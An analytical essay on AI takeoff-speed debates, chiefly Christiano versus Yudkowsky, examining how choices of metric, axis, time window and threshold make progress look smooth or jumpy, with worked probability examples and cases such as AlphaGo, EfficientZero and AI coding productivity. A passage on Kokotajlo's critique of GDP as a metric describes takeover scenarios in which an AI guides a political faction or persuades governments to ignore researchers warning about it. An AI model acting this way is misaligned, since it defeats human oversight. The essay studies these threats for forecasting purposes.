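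Nuclear weapons seem to fit this argument, since they brought a leap in explosive power per unit of weight but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and doesn't know how strong the support for it is. Cost-effectiveness also matters mainly to buyers, not to the people a weapon is used against, so it can stay on trend while the military situation changes suddenly.

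The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. If they don't learn that 500 metres per second is useful until a gun happens to reach it, they won't have spent much on getting there, and value for money will jump. Developers of language models were partly in this position with GPT-3, because they could predict its loss but not its abilities.

Software raises another difficulty because a developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it cheaply, whereas the gun manufacturer pays the high price for every gun. If rivals soon offer similar models, competition could give customers most of the gain. AI Impacts replies to a related argument that easy copying rarely causes a jump, because a new audio player, for example, replaces a slightly worse one that people already have on all their machines. This reasoning works for audio players but not where the slightly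 worse product is useless, as a boat with a range of 96 kilometres is to someone who wants to reach the island.

Some thresholds come from physics. In a nuclear pile, each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. At k = 0.999, one neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − k), or 1,000, before the reaction dies out. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and keeps rising. In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. He expects self-improving AI to behave similarly. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander doubts the comparison because AI has no equivalent of neutron decay and coding tools already speed up AI research a little.

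### Chimps, humans and metrics nobody was optimising

Effort can make progress gradual only on metrics that people are trying to improve. AI Impacts notes that the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest in them, but we would learn nothing about technology from the increase.

Human evolution is a more serious case. Alexander writes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimps and from chimps to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If AI works the same way, many equal increases in scale may bring modest improvements before one transforms the world.

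Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Evolution changes animals steadily on the metric it optimises, but other metrics can change very quickly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but never set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that evolution can't select for skills because they will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal.

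Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to do it. A small change in design can therefore bring many abilities at once, and even developers who want useful systems may find no intermediate version worth much. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the more general point that whether optimising a metric makes it rise smoothly depends on which designs are possible and how the search moves between them.

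In his reply, Christiano explains why usefulness could jump in evolution, but he doesn't show that it would have risen smoothly if evolution had been selecting for it. He also attributes some apparent jumps, such as AlphaGo's at the game of Go, to an earlier lack of interest in AI. This can be tested, because if he is right, such jumps should become rarer as investment grows.

### Beating the champion

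Chess programs improved along a fairly smooth curve, but people remember 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On the Elo scale, a program's expected score in one game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its rating minus its opponent's. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same, and they play matches of 11 games with no draws.

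| Years before or after equality | Rating difference | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 before | −300 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 4 before | −200 | 24% | 3% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 17% |
| Equal | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 after | +100 | 64% | 83% |
| 4 after | +200 | 76% | 97% |

The chance that a machine wins a match against the champion rises from 3 to 97 percent over eight years, but recording only whether a machine has beaten the champion reduces this rise to a single date. The machine's rating rises by the same amount in the year of that first win as in any other year.

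The champion is also only one of the players the program overtakes. If a club player is rated 1,600 and the champion 2,800, a program that gains 50 points a year takes 24 years to get from one to the other. If all human ratings lay within 100 points of each other, it would take two years to pass everyone. It would also take two years to cover the full 1,200 points if it gained 600 a year. Whether the human range is narrow therefore depends on how fast machines improve as well as how much people differ.

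The argument for a human-competition threshold is that, in a world that people dominate, an AI slightly worse than a person might be worth little, and one slightly better might be worth a great deal. AI Impacts considers this argument weak because people vary widely in skill, but says it would reconsider if evidence showed that the human range is very narrow on some important cognitive dimension. Even compared with a single worker, an AI is better at some tasks and worse at others. An employer can give the AI the tasks it does better and leave the rest to the worker, so a sharp switch occurs only when the employer has to choose one or the other.

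Costs also make the change more gradual. If an AI does a certain kind of work as well as people do, and its price halves every year, it will undercut someone who charges $12.50 an hour four years after it undercuts someone who charges $200.

However, some jobs are hard to divide. A self-driving car needs to be safe in every situation before regulators let it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. Navigation won't improve as suddenly, because human drivers already use computers for it. AI Impacts argues that people replace one kind of process with another quite often, but large discontinuities are still rare.

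### World output and the four-year doubling

World output covers many kinds of work, and Christiano thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

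In the earlier example, with AI output tripling every year, the takeoff narrowly failed to count as slow. A more general version shows how much the verdict depends on the speed of growth. Suppose people's output stays at 1, and AI's output, a, grows by a factor of g every year. If the two simply add up, total output first begins to double within a year when

(1 + g × a) / (1 + a) = 2, which gives a = 1 / (g − 2)

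Over the four years before that, total output has grown by a factor of (1 + a) / (1 + a/g⁴).

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | Twice people's output | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | Equal to people's output | 1.98-fold | Fast, just |
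| 4-fold | Half of people's output | 1.50-fold | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in all three rows, but the takeoff counts as fast rather than slow if output grows more than about threefold a year.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that several factors should make the real takeoff slower than this model implies. People and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, and AI research needs computers and experiments as well as labour. But AI systems may concentrate on AI research much more than people do, which would speed up takeoff. The reply concludes that takeoff will probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending largely on how AI research is valued relative to other work.

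Measured output can also hide large differences in how much AI lowers prices. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods that it doesn't affect. What used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same spending buys 2.0 times as much. The thousandfold difference in price raises measured output by only about 10%. Real figures would be less simple, partly because statisticians update the mix of goods over time.

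Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, has a more basic objection. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the usual measure of a country's output.) He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argues that it could easily come years before economic growth speeds up. To accelerate the world economy, AI has to become cheaper than workers in many jobs, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction. The point of no return might even come without an AI seizing power, if it could persuade governments to ignore the researchers warning about it.

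Kokotajlo points out that Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. In a discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he disputes a claim that growth was already high by historical standards before then. He says he chose 1700 because an acceleration first became visible then, and much of the conquest had already happened. He accepts that the analogy is loose, and that the point of no return might come after growth accelerates.

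Two of his scenarios show how the criterion could mislead people about how much warning they will get. In one, companies take years to deploy new technology, and everyone can see profitable AI products and alarming failures in the meantime. Growth then goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The government soon neutralises its opponents, but the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. If the cost halved every year, it would take nearly nine years to fall to $25 an hour. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by this criterion, although the decisive moment came early.

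Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given warning and whether many projects have advanced AI. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but much harder to plot on a graph.

Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so a faster designer would change little. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises a similar problem for housing and medicine.

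These objections show that normal economic growth doesn't rule out rapid progress in AI. They also make the prediction of a sudden takeoff harder to test, because Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. Christiano offers to make predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and asks people who reject these measures to suggest others. If they can't, no evidence from before the disaster could count against their view.

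### More code, but not more users

Researchers can compare ability with its effects more directly in software, because they can count what programmers produce at each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year as the adopters may have been using it privately.

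The table shows the effects about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
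| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column also includes agents that work on their own, except in the releases row, because those agents can't publish releases. Its totals come from adding the separate percentages. If the gains from agents compounded with those from autocomplete, commits would be 3.3 times as high rather than 2.8.

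Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. With the values they estimated from autocomplete, and human effort unchanged, the usual form of this model gives

growth in output = (0.75 × g^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where g is the factor by which incoming work has grown. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 percent, because people would still have to deal with it. Starting from autocomplete's 228 percent more code, the formula predicts 54 percent more files changed and, after four more stages, 9 percent more releases. The real figures were 51 and 10 percent. Demirer and colleagues chose the values to fit these results, so the match is weak evidence for the model. Agents raised output at the middle stages by more than it predicts, probably because they help with those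 stages directly. The gap between code and releases may therefore narrow as AI takes over more of the work.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, the researchers looked at two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software, compared with 109 percent for agents that work alongside developers, so timing probably explains only a small part of the agents' effect.

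The app stores show an even bigger gap. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and Google's store stopped shrinking and partly recovered. But the total number of ratings and downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

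Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps don't help people find software that suits them better, but that doesn't follow from the shares alone. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. The flat totals do make it unlikely that users have benefited much so far. The data don't show whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI might be making more difference.

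AI appears to have transformed programming if we count lines of code, but the number of downloads shows nothing unusual. For a company that pays programmers, the rise in releases is probably more informative than either measure, though it doesn't show whether the releases are any good.

AI can also make its own effects harder to measure. METR found that experienced developers took about 20 percent longer with AI tools in the first half of 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. If AI doubled the speed of half the developers but didn't help the others, and everyone in the first group refused to take part, the experiment would find no benefit.

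### How definitions turn trends into dates

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what counts as AGI. *Thoughts on short timelines* gives two definitions. One requires AI to be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and the other requires autonomous machines to contribute at least half of the global economy. According to the post, the choice doesn't matter much for its argument, but the two definitions could be met years apart, since slow regulators and unfinished factories delay only the second.

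When two definitions set different levels on the same scale, and ability grows exponentially, the dates differ by

years = ln(higher level / lower level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If the imaginary AI's IQ triples every year, raising the threshold in the definition from 100 to 200 moves the date it is reached by less than eight months. If its IQ grows by 10 percent a year, the same change moves the date by more than seven years. People who expect slow progress therefore have more reason to argue about definitions than people who expect fast progress.

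Davidson's three-year takeoff starts at a lower threshold, AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. His best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* is that AGI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as that. His full report, published by Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks. If effective compute grew 11-fold a year, the rate for leading developers in the study by Fogelson and colleagues, the 10,000-fold increase would take 3.8 years. At the 3.8-fold rate for a developer on a fixed budget, it would take 6.9 years. Davidson's own estimate is shorter, partly because AI helps with the research in his model.

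Questions on forecasting sites need equally precise wording. Metaculus, where people publish probabilities for future events, turned Christiano's criterion into a question. Alexander reports that forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 69 percent chance, down about 4 points after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky. But world output may never double within a year, perhaps because growth stays modest or a catastrophe comes first. The forecast then depends on how the question counts those outcomes, which have little to do with whether AI improves smoothly.

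Developers' risk levels also make gradual trends look like changes on particular dates. OpenAI, for example, grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and requires stronger safeguards at the higher level. When a company announces that a model has reached a new level, the model may be only slightly more capable than the last one.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network shows how much the date a rule first applies can depend on its threshold. A rule for models that complete half the steps on average would have first applied in February 2026, to Claude Opus 4.6. A rule for models that finish the attack at least once would have first applied in April, to Claude Mythos Preview, and a rule for models that finish it in more than half their runs would have first applied in May, to a newer version of Mythos Preview.

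The date also depends on how much proof the rule requires. Suppose a developer must act unless its tests rule out a true success rate of 50 percent or more. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs would trigger the rule in April, because a model with a 50 percent success rate has a 17 percent chance of succeeding three times or fewer. If the developer must act only once tests show that the rate is above 50 percent, the newer version's six successes wouldn't trigger the rule even in May, because a model with a 50 percent success rate has a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least six times.

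## Choosing the graph after the fact

A company can write a threshold into its rules before it tests a model, but people who argue about whether past progress was gradual usually pick their metric when they can already see which graphs are smooth.

Suppose a technology's progress can be graphed in ten independent ways, and each graph has a 20 percent chance of looking smooth. The chance that at least one looks smooth is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If each graph also has a 10 percent chance of showing a clear break, the chance that at least one shows a break is 65 percent, and the chance of finding at least one of each kind is 57 percent. Two people could then use accurate graphs of the same technology to reach opposite conclusions.

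Graphs of the same technology tend to move together, so the chance that at least one is smooth is lower than it would be if they were independent. If ten related graphs vary only as much as three independent ones would, that chance is 49 percent.

A smooth graph is stronger evidence of gradual progress if somebody chose it before seeing the results. Suppose each of ten independent graphs has a 60 percent chance of looking smooth if progress is gradual, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. A smooth graph chosen in advance triples the odds that progress is gradual. If somebody searches all ten and shows only the smoothest, the odds rise by just 12 percent, because the search would probably have found a smooth graph even if progress weren't gradual. Publishing all ten is more informative than either approach. Six smooth graphs out of ten would multiply the odds by 46, and two out of ten would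 divide them by 28.

### How far ahead of trend AlphaGo was

Yudkowsky accuses people who expect smooth progress of searching for smooth graphs in this way, and his main example is AlphaGo. The AI company DeepMind's program beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. In a written conversation in September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to work out how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend.

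Christiano first measured the gain in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. He said programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained one of those stones. On this graph, AlphaGo was roughly on trend. But Christiano added that it was only a prototype and that its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which gained about eight more stones, was a better guide. He estimated that this put DeepMind five or six years ahead of schedule.

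Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had searched the past for a metric that made the result look predictable. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, and repeated the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so AlphaGo Zero's 3,200-point lead over the best system of 2012 amounted to 16 years of progress in five years.

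| Result | Years of progress at the old rate | Years elapsed | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, one stone a year | 4 to 5 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 200 Elo points a year | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 230 Elo points (one stone) a year | 13.9 | 5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 200 points a year, less two years for faster hardware during play | 14 | 5 | 9 |

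Christiano made the hardware deduction himself. He also thought DeepMind had overstated the difference by having its programs play one another. His final estimate was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress, so AlphaGo Zero qualifies if programs had been gaining 200 points a year but not if they had been gaining 230.

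Changing the metric therefore didn't help Christiano's case, and he accepted the larger figure. He also pointed out that the Go graph dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it with hindsight. He had taken it from a report on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation.

Still, a graph can exist before an event without anyone having said it was the one to watch. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had predicted on record that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano began searching his old comments, and the conversation moved on.

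Yudkowsky had no such prediction to show either. Forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee, and he hadn't disagreed, though he grew nervous before the match and advised a friend to buy their way out of a bet on it. He said that in 2015 he couldn't have named Go as the trend that would break. Christiano replied that if they would both have made the same forecasts, AlphaGo wasn't evidence that either had the better way of forecasting. This seems right. AlphaGo is evidence that large jumps happen in games, but it favours Yudkowsky's method over Christiano's only if Yudkowsky's had made the jump seem more likely beforehand.

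### Time or money on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis is also a choice. In a conversation a week earlier, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed plotting Go strength against research spending instead of time. Christiano expected that graph to look unremarkable, because DeepMind had assigned a large team to a problem that individual programmers had worked on before.

Suppose every doubling of spending adds 200 Elo points, and spending doubles every year. If one company then spends 32 times as much as anyone did the year before, its program gains 1,000 points. This looks like five years of progress in one year on a graph of Elo against time, but it falls exactly on the existing trend line on a graph of Elo against spending.

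The second graph explains the jump, but it would have helped a forecaster in 2014 only if they had also foreseen the spending. Christiano's claim about AI doesn't depend on that kind of foresight, because he expects companies to be spending so much on the important technologies already that nobody can suddenly spend 32 times more. He accepted that this could be wrong, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

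Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could even label the vertical axis on a graph of progress in AI as a whole. He felt that progress was faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but when he imagined a sceptic asking what had been faster, he had no answer. Christiano offered two measures, the computing power needed to do a fixed task and the quality of the output from fixed resources. He conceded that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

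### Chess engines and a forecast from 1988

In a discussion with Yudkowsky and other colleagues, Christiano asked him to predict, before they looked at the graph, how chess-engine strength had changed over time and whether neural networks would show up as a jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope would rise a little at Deep Blue, level off, and jump again when DeepMind's programs arrived. But he said he had no strong opinion, and couldn't remember anyone saying at the time that the chess trend was breaking upwards.

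Christiano then produced a list of the best computer ratings by year. Its last entry probably covered only the first engines to use neural networks, before their developers had refined them, so he said he didn't know how large the effect was either. The guess came before the data, as it should, but the guess was too vague and the data ended too early for the test to decide anything.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what an old forecast had said. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations per second. He projected that, if the trend in computing continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered a failed prediction of human-level AI in about 2010, while Christiano remembered a prediction for about 2030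 and suggested that it was still reasonable from Yudkowsky's perspective.

Both dates come from the same trend line, in which the price falls 10,000-fold in twenty years, or by half every 18 months. The forecast depends on which price matters. Cotra thought Moravec had meant the cheap computer, because many people would need to experiment with them. Christiano agreed that the book read that way, but admitted that the reason for choosing the cheap machine wasn't very convincing. Yudkowsky saw this ambiguity as the whole problem, because readers can decide later which threshold the forecaster must have meant. "Trend lines permit anything", he said, and he imagined someone after a catastrophe fitting a curve to the last three years and announcing that nothing had departed from trend.

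### The Wright brothers and the atomic bomb

In another conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the Wright brothers' aeroplane was an example of. Yudkowsky's view was that earlier machines didn't fly and then one did. He doubted that anyone following travel trends at the time could have used them to predict the flight, even though historians can fit it into a long story about travel.

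Cotra answered with her account of Christiano's view. She said that first flights do happen suddenly, but the aircraft are poor prototypes that matter little until years of investment have improved them. Christiano would expect a smooth graph only for things that many people were working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody was trying to improve the height a powered aeroplane could reach, so a jump there would not be surprising.

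This rule narrows the choice of graphs a good deal, and people can apply it beforehand. The two sides still drew different comparisons with AI. Yudkowsky compared the first flight with the arrival of AGI. According to Cotra, Christiano compared it with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew attention to deep learning in 2012, and thought AI was already in the long period of improvement that follows a first flight. The history of aviation can't show which comparison is right, because the disagreement is about where AI is now.

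The atomic bomb looks sudden on a graph of explosive power, but less so on one of cost-effectiveness. Yudkowsky teased Christiano and colleagues that somebody could surely make even the bomb look like ordinary progress by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending. Christiano accepted the bomb as the extreme case among known technologies, and asked for any other example of such a sudden and important change. He also said that people had looked at every example they could find, so critics couldn't fairly accuse them of picking only gradual ones.

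### A jump that shrank when the unit changed

Graphs that seem to show a break in a trend can also mislead people who find them after the fact. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result refuted Christiano's view outright, if it was true. The size of the improvement depended on the comparison.

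| Comparison | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Average score after 100,000 frames, against the previous best | 2.7 times |
| Median score after 100,000 frames, against the previous best | 2.8 times |
| Frames used, against the 200 million that DeepMind's MuZero trained on | 2,000 times at most |
| Frames MuZero would need to match EfficientZero's score, as estimated by Gwern | About 4 times |

Yudkowsky argued that the first two figures meant little, because you can't tell from a score 2.8 times higher how far ahead a program is. He wanted to know how much more practice the older program would have needed to match the newer one, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. They agreed on this measure before either had a good figure for it. The 2,000-fold figure overstates the gain because MuZero reached higher scores with its 200 million frames.

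Christiano guessed that the best programs had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. Even this short series depends on which program counts as the predecessor. The previous record on this test belonged to a program from a smaller academic group, not to MuZero. If that program was 1.4 times as efficient as MuZero, the last two gains become 2.8-fold and 2.9-fold instead of twofold and fourfold, and the apparent acceleration disappears.

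Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument hadn't stopped once the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, since that much improvement over two years was normal for software. DeepMind soon published similar results, and Yudkowsky conceded a point to Christiano. He blamed his mistake partly on a winner's curse. Researchers present their results in exciting ways, and the results that readers notice tend to be the most exaggerated.

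The true gain remained uncertain. Gwern had extended a line on a published graph, Christiano suspected the real figure was above four, and the paper's first author told Yudkowsky the team hadn't measured it systematically.

### Where a field begins and ends

Christiano expects big jumps to be rare in fields where many people work. A commenter on his conversation with Yudkowsky objected that this prediction depends on where someone draws a field's boundary. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but the wider field of flight, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any surprise, a defender of the prediction could draw the boundary tightly around the successful idea and say hardly anyone had been working on it.

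The size of a jump also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Suppose a field consists of 100 equally important subfields, and output in each grows by 10 percent a year. If output in one subfield suddenly grows tenfold, a graph of that subfield shows a tenfold jump, but a graph of the whole field shows growth rising from 10 to 19 percent for that year. The commenter added that in practice a few subfields have much more impact than the rest, so an average weighted by importance would still show some jumps.

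Christiano replied that most progress in fields with a lot of spending and impact is gradual "for most ways of measuring". This is a claim about most graphs, so a single graph can't establish or refute it. He also expects that a new approach that takes over will usually start out worse than the old one and improve faster, and that in large fields people will notice and invest before the two lines cross. An observer who plots both can then predict the crossing.

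The commenter thought this was compatible with a different kind of surprise, in which a new idea causes no jump in the best available performance but makes it improve faster from then on. Extrapolating the old trend would then underestimate later performance, even though the graph showed no jump. Christiano's method of plotting both lines works only once the new approach exists and someone has thought to measure it.

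### What a search for jumps can tell us

AI Impacts tried to replace arguments over single examples with a survey of 37 technological trends, including ship sizes, bridge lengths and explosive power. For each technology, the researchers looked for metrics that seemed interesting and had usable records. They found ten discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

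Their example of a 95-year discontinuity, a rise from 600 to 800 in five years, assumed a steady earlier rate of 2 a year. If the analyst treats the earlier trend as exponential, with the same growth of 2 units in its last year, the discontinuity shrinks only to 81 years. The estimate of the earlier rate matters far more. An analyst who looks at a shorter stretch of the past and finds a rate of 10 a year gets a discontinuity of 15 years, and one who finds 20 a year gets 5 years, too few to count as a discontinuity.

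We can't calculate a simple frequency of jumps from the survey, partly because the researchers were looking for jumps. Dividing the ten events by the 37 trends wouldn't work either, because one event can break several trends and a trend can break more than once. Counting events that jump on only one metric also raises the total. If an ordinary event had a 5 percent chance of showing a jump on any one metric, and researchers tried five independent metrics, 23 percent of ordinary events would show a jump on at least one.

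Even in a perfect sample, the frequency of jumps wouldn't show how much of the progress came from them. Suppose a trend has 100 years of ordinary progress and one jump worth another 100 years. Jumps are then very rare per year, but that one jump accounts for half of all the progress. Christiano claims that such jumps don't account for most progress, so to test this researchers would have to add up the progress on each trend as well as count the jumps.

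Christiano and colleagues also disagreed about the survey's relevance to AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the conversation, thought the history of technology showed that useful ideas are not concentrated in a few great discoveries. When thousands or millions of people contribute, their many small advances average out. He therefore thought an unprecedented algorithmic leap just as AGI arrives would require separate luck. He still expected progress to accelerate wildly at that point, as AI increasingly helped to improve AI.

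Yudkowsky thought bridge lengths had nothing to do with the question. His colleague Rob Bensinger similarly argued that whether there is an algorithm for general intelligence that needs little compute is a fact about the physical world, and doesn't depend on whether bridge lengths grew smoothly. Cotra replied that the survey measures how often a clever innovation produces a large gain in something people are already trying hard to improve, which doesn't require bridges to resemble AI.

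The survey seems useful for that narrower purpose. It shows that large jumps happen, and it gives someone who expects one in AI a reason to explain what makes AI unusual. It can't rule out a jump in AI, because the sample contains few technologies that resemble AI.

### How the window can reverse a trend

An analyst also chooses which dates to include. Fits to METR's time horizons gave doubling times of 197 or 89 days, depending on the starting year, but both showed growth. In Zhu's 2026 index of the price of a task done by AI, even the direction of the trend depends on whether the window is 7 or 13 months long.

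Such a reversal can occur even when the data are accurate. Suppose the price of a task falls from $10 to $4 in six months and then climbs to $6 over the next seven. The price has risen by 50 percent over the last seven months but fallen by 40 percent over the full thirteen. An analyst who says only that prices are rising or falling has left out the period measured, which determines the answer.

The short window is better for setting next month's budget if the recent price rise reflects a lasting change. If the rise comes from a temporary shortage, the long window better shows how cheap AI is becoming. An analyst who can't tell whether the rise will last should show both. The most suspicious choice is an odd starting date that has no stated reason and falls on a peak or trough in prices.

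### Committing to a measure in advance

The simplest remedy is to write down the metric, its scale, the window and what would count as a break before the results come in. Christiano gave an example of such a forecast when he and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming model. He thought its income might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would mean less than $320 million a year after five more years. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting against this, but he asked how they would measure whether income had been jumpy, and noted that competition could keep income low even if the tool became far more valuable.

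Forecasts like this can also be proved wrong. Christiano mentioned that he had lost a bet that semiconductor companies would do better than Nvidia over the previous year. They rose by 50 percent, while Nvidia rose by 70 percent.

A second safeguard is to choose measures that people are trying to improve, based on the argument that effort tends to smooth out progress. But forecasters need to say in advance which measures those are, because after a jump it is easy to say that nobody had been trying very hard. Christiano came close to doing this when he and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero.

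Christiano ranked several areas by how many people worked on them, from learning Atari games with little practice to the computer vision of 2021. He predicted that any AI capable of transforming the world would come from a far more crowded area than any of these. He said it would seriously challenge his view if clever ideas from uncrowded areas led to big applications.

A smooth trend on a heavily targeted benchmark may reflect steady work on the test itself. Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that he expects benchmark trends to continue partly because researchers tune their systems to the benchmarks. He expected people's impressions of how intelligent a system is to be harder to game, but those impressions are also much harder to graph.

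Cotra suggested a third remedy, which is to choose a basket of benchmarks and bet on how many will break upwards from the trend within two or three years. Suppose the basket holds 20, and Christiano gives each a 5 percent chance of breaking while Yudkowsky gives each 20 percent. If the breaks are independent, the chance of three or more is 7.5 percent on Christiano's estimate and 79 percent on Yudkowsky's. The basket would separate their views much better than any single benchmark. But one new method can lift many benchmarks together, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024, and then 20 benchmarks provide little more evidence than a few.

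Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break. He expected that AI would take less and less time to go from human level to far beyond it, from one skill to the next. But he predicted that Christiano would look at the same data, call the shrinking times a trend, and bet on it too. He thought they would both start from whatever a good forecaster would say, and so would find little to bet on.

A single bet can also mislead because quiet months and jumps provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose one forecaster expects a jump in 2 percent of months and another expects one in 6 percent. Each quiet month slightly favours the first forecaster, but each jump triples the odds in favour of the second, so it takes about 26 quiet months to cancel one jump.

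Yudkowsky made the same point when he and Christiano looked back at EfficientZero. He said that even if progress were jerky, Christiano would win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win it back once every year or two.

### The Olympiad bet and other scored forecasts

Christiano had forecast how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He and Yudkowsky later agreed on a narrower question, whether AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the contest's six problems, enough for gold.

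Yudkowsky won, but neither man had thought the result likely. If we take Christiano's probability as exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16, the result doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's way of forecasting is better, at least for questions like this. Someone who began with no preference should now think there is a two-in-three chance that it is. Had no system won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10 percent.

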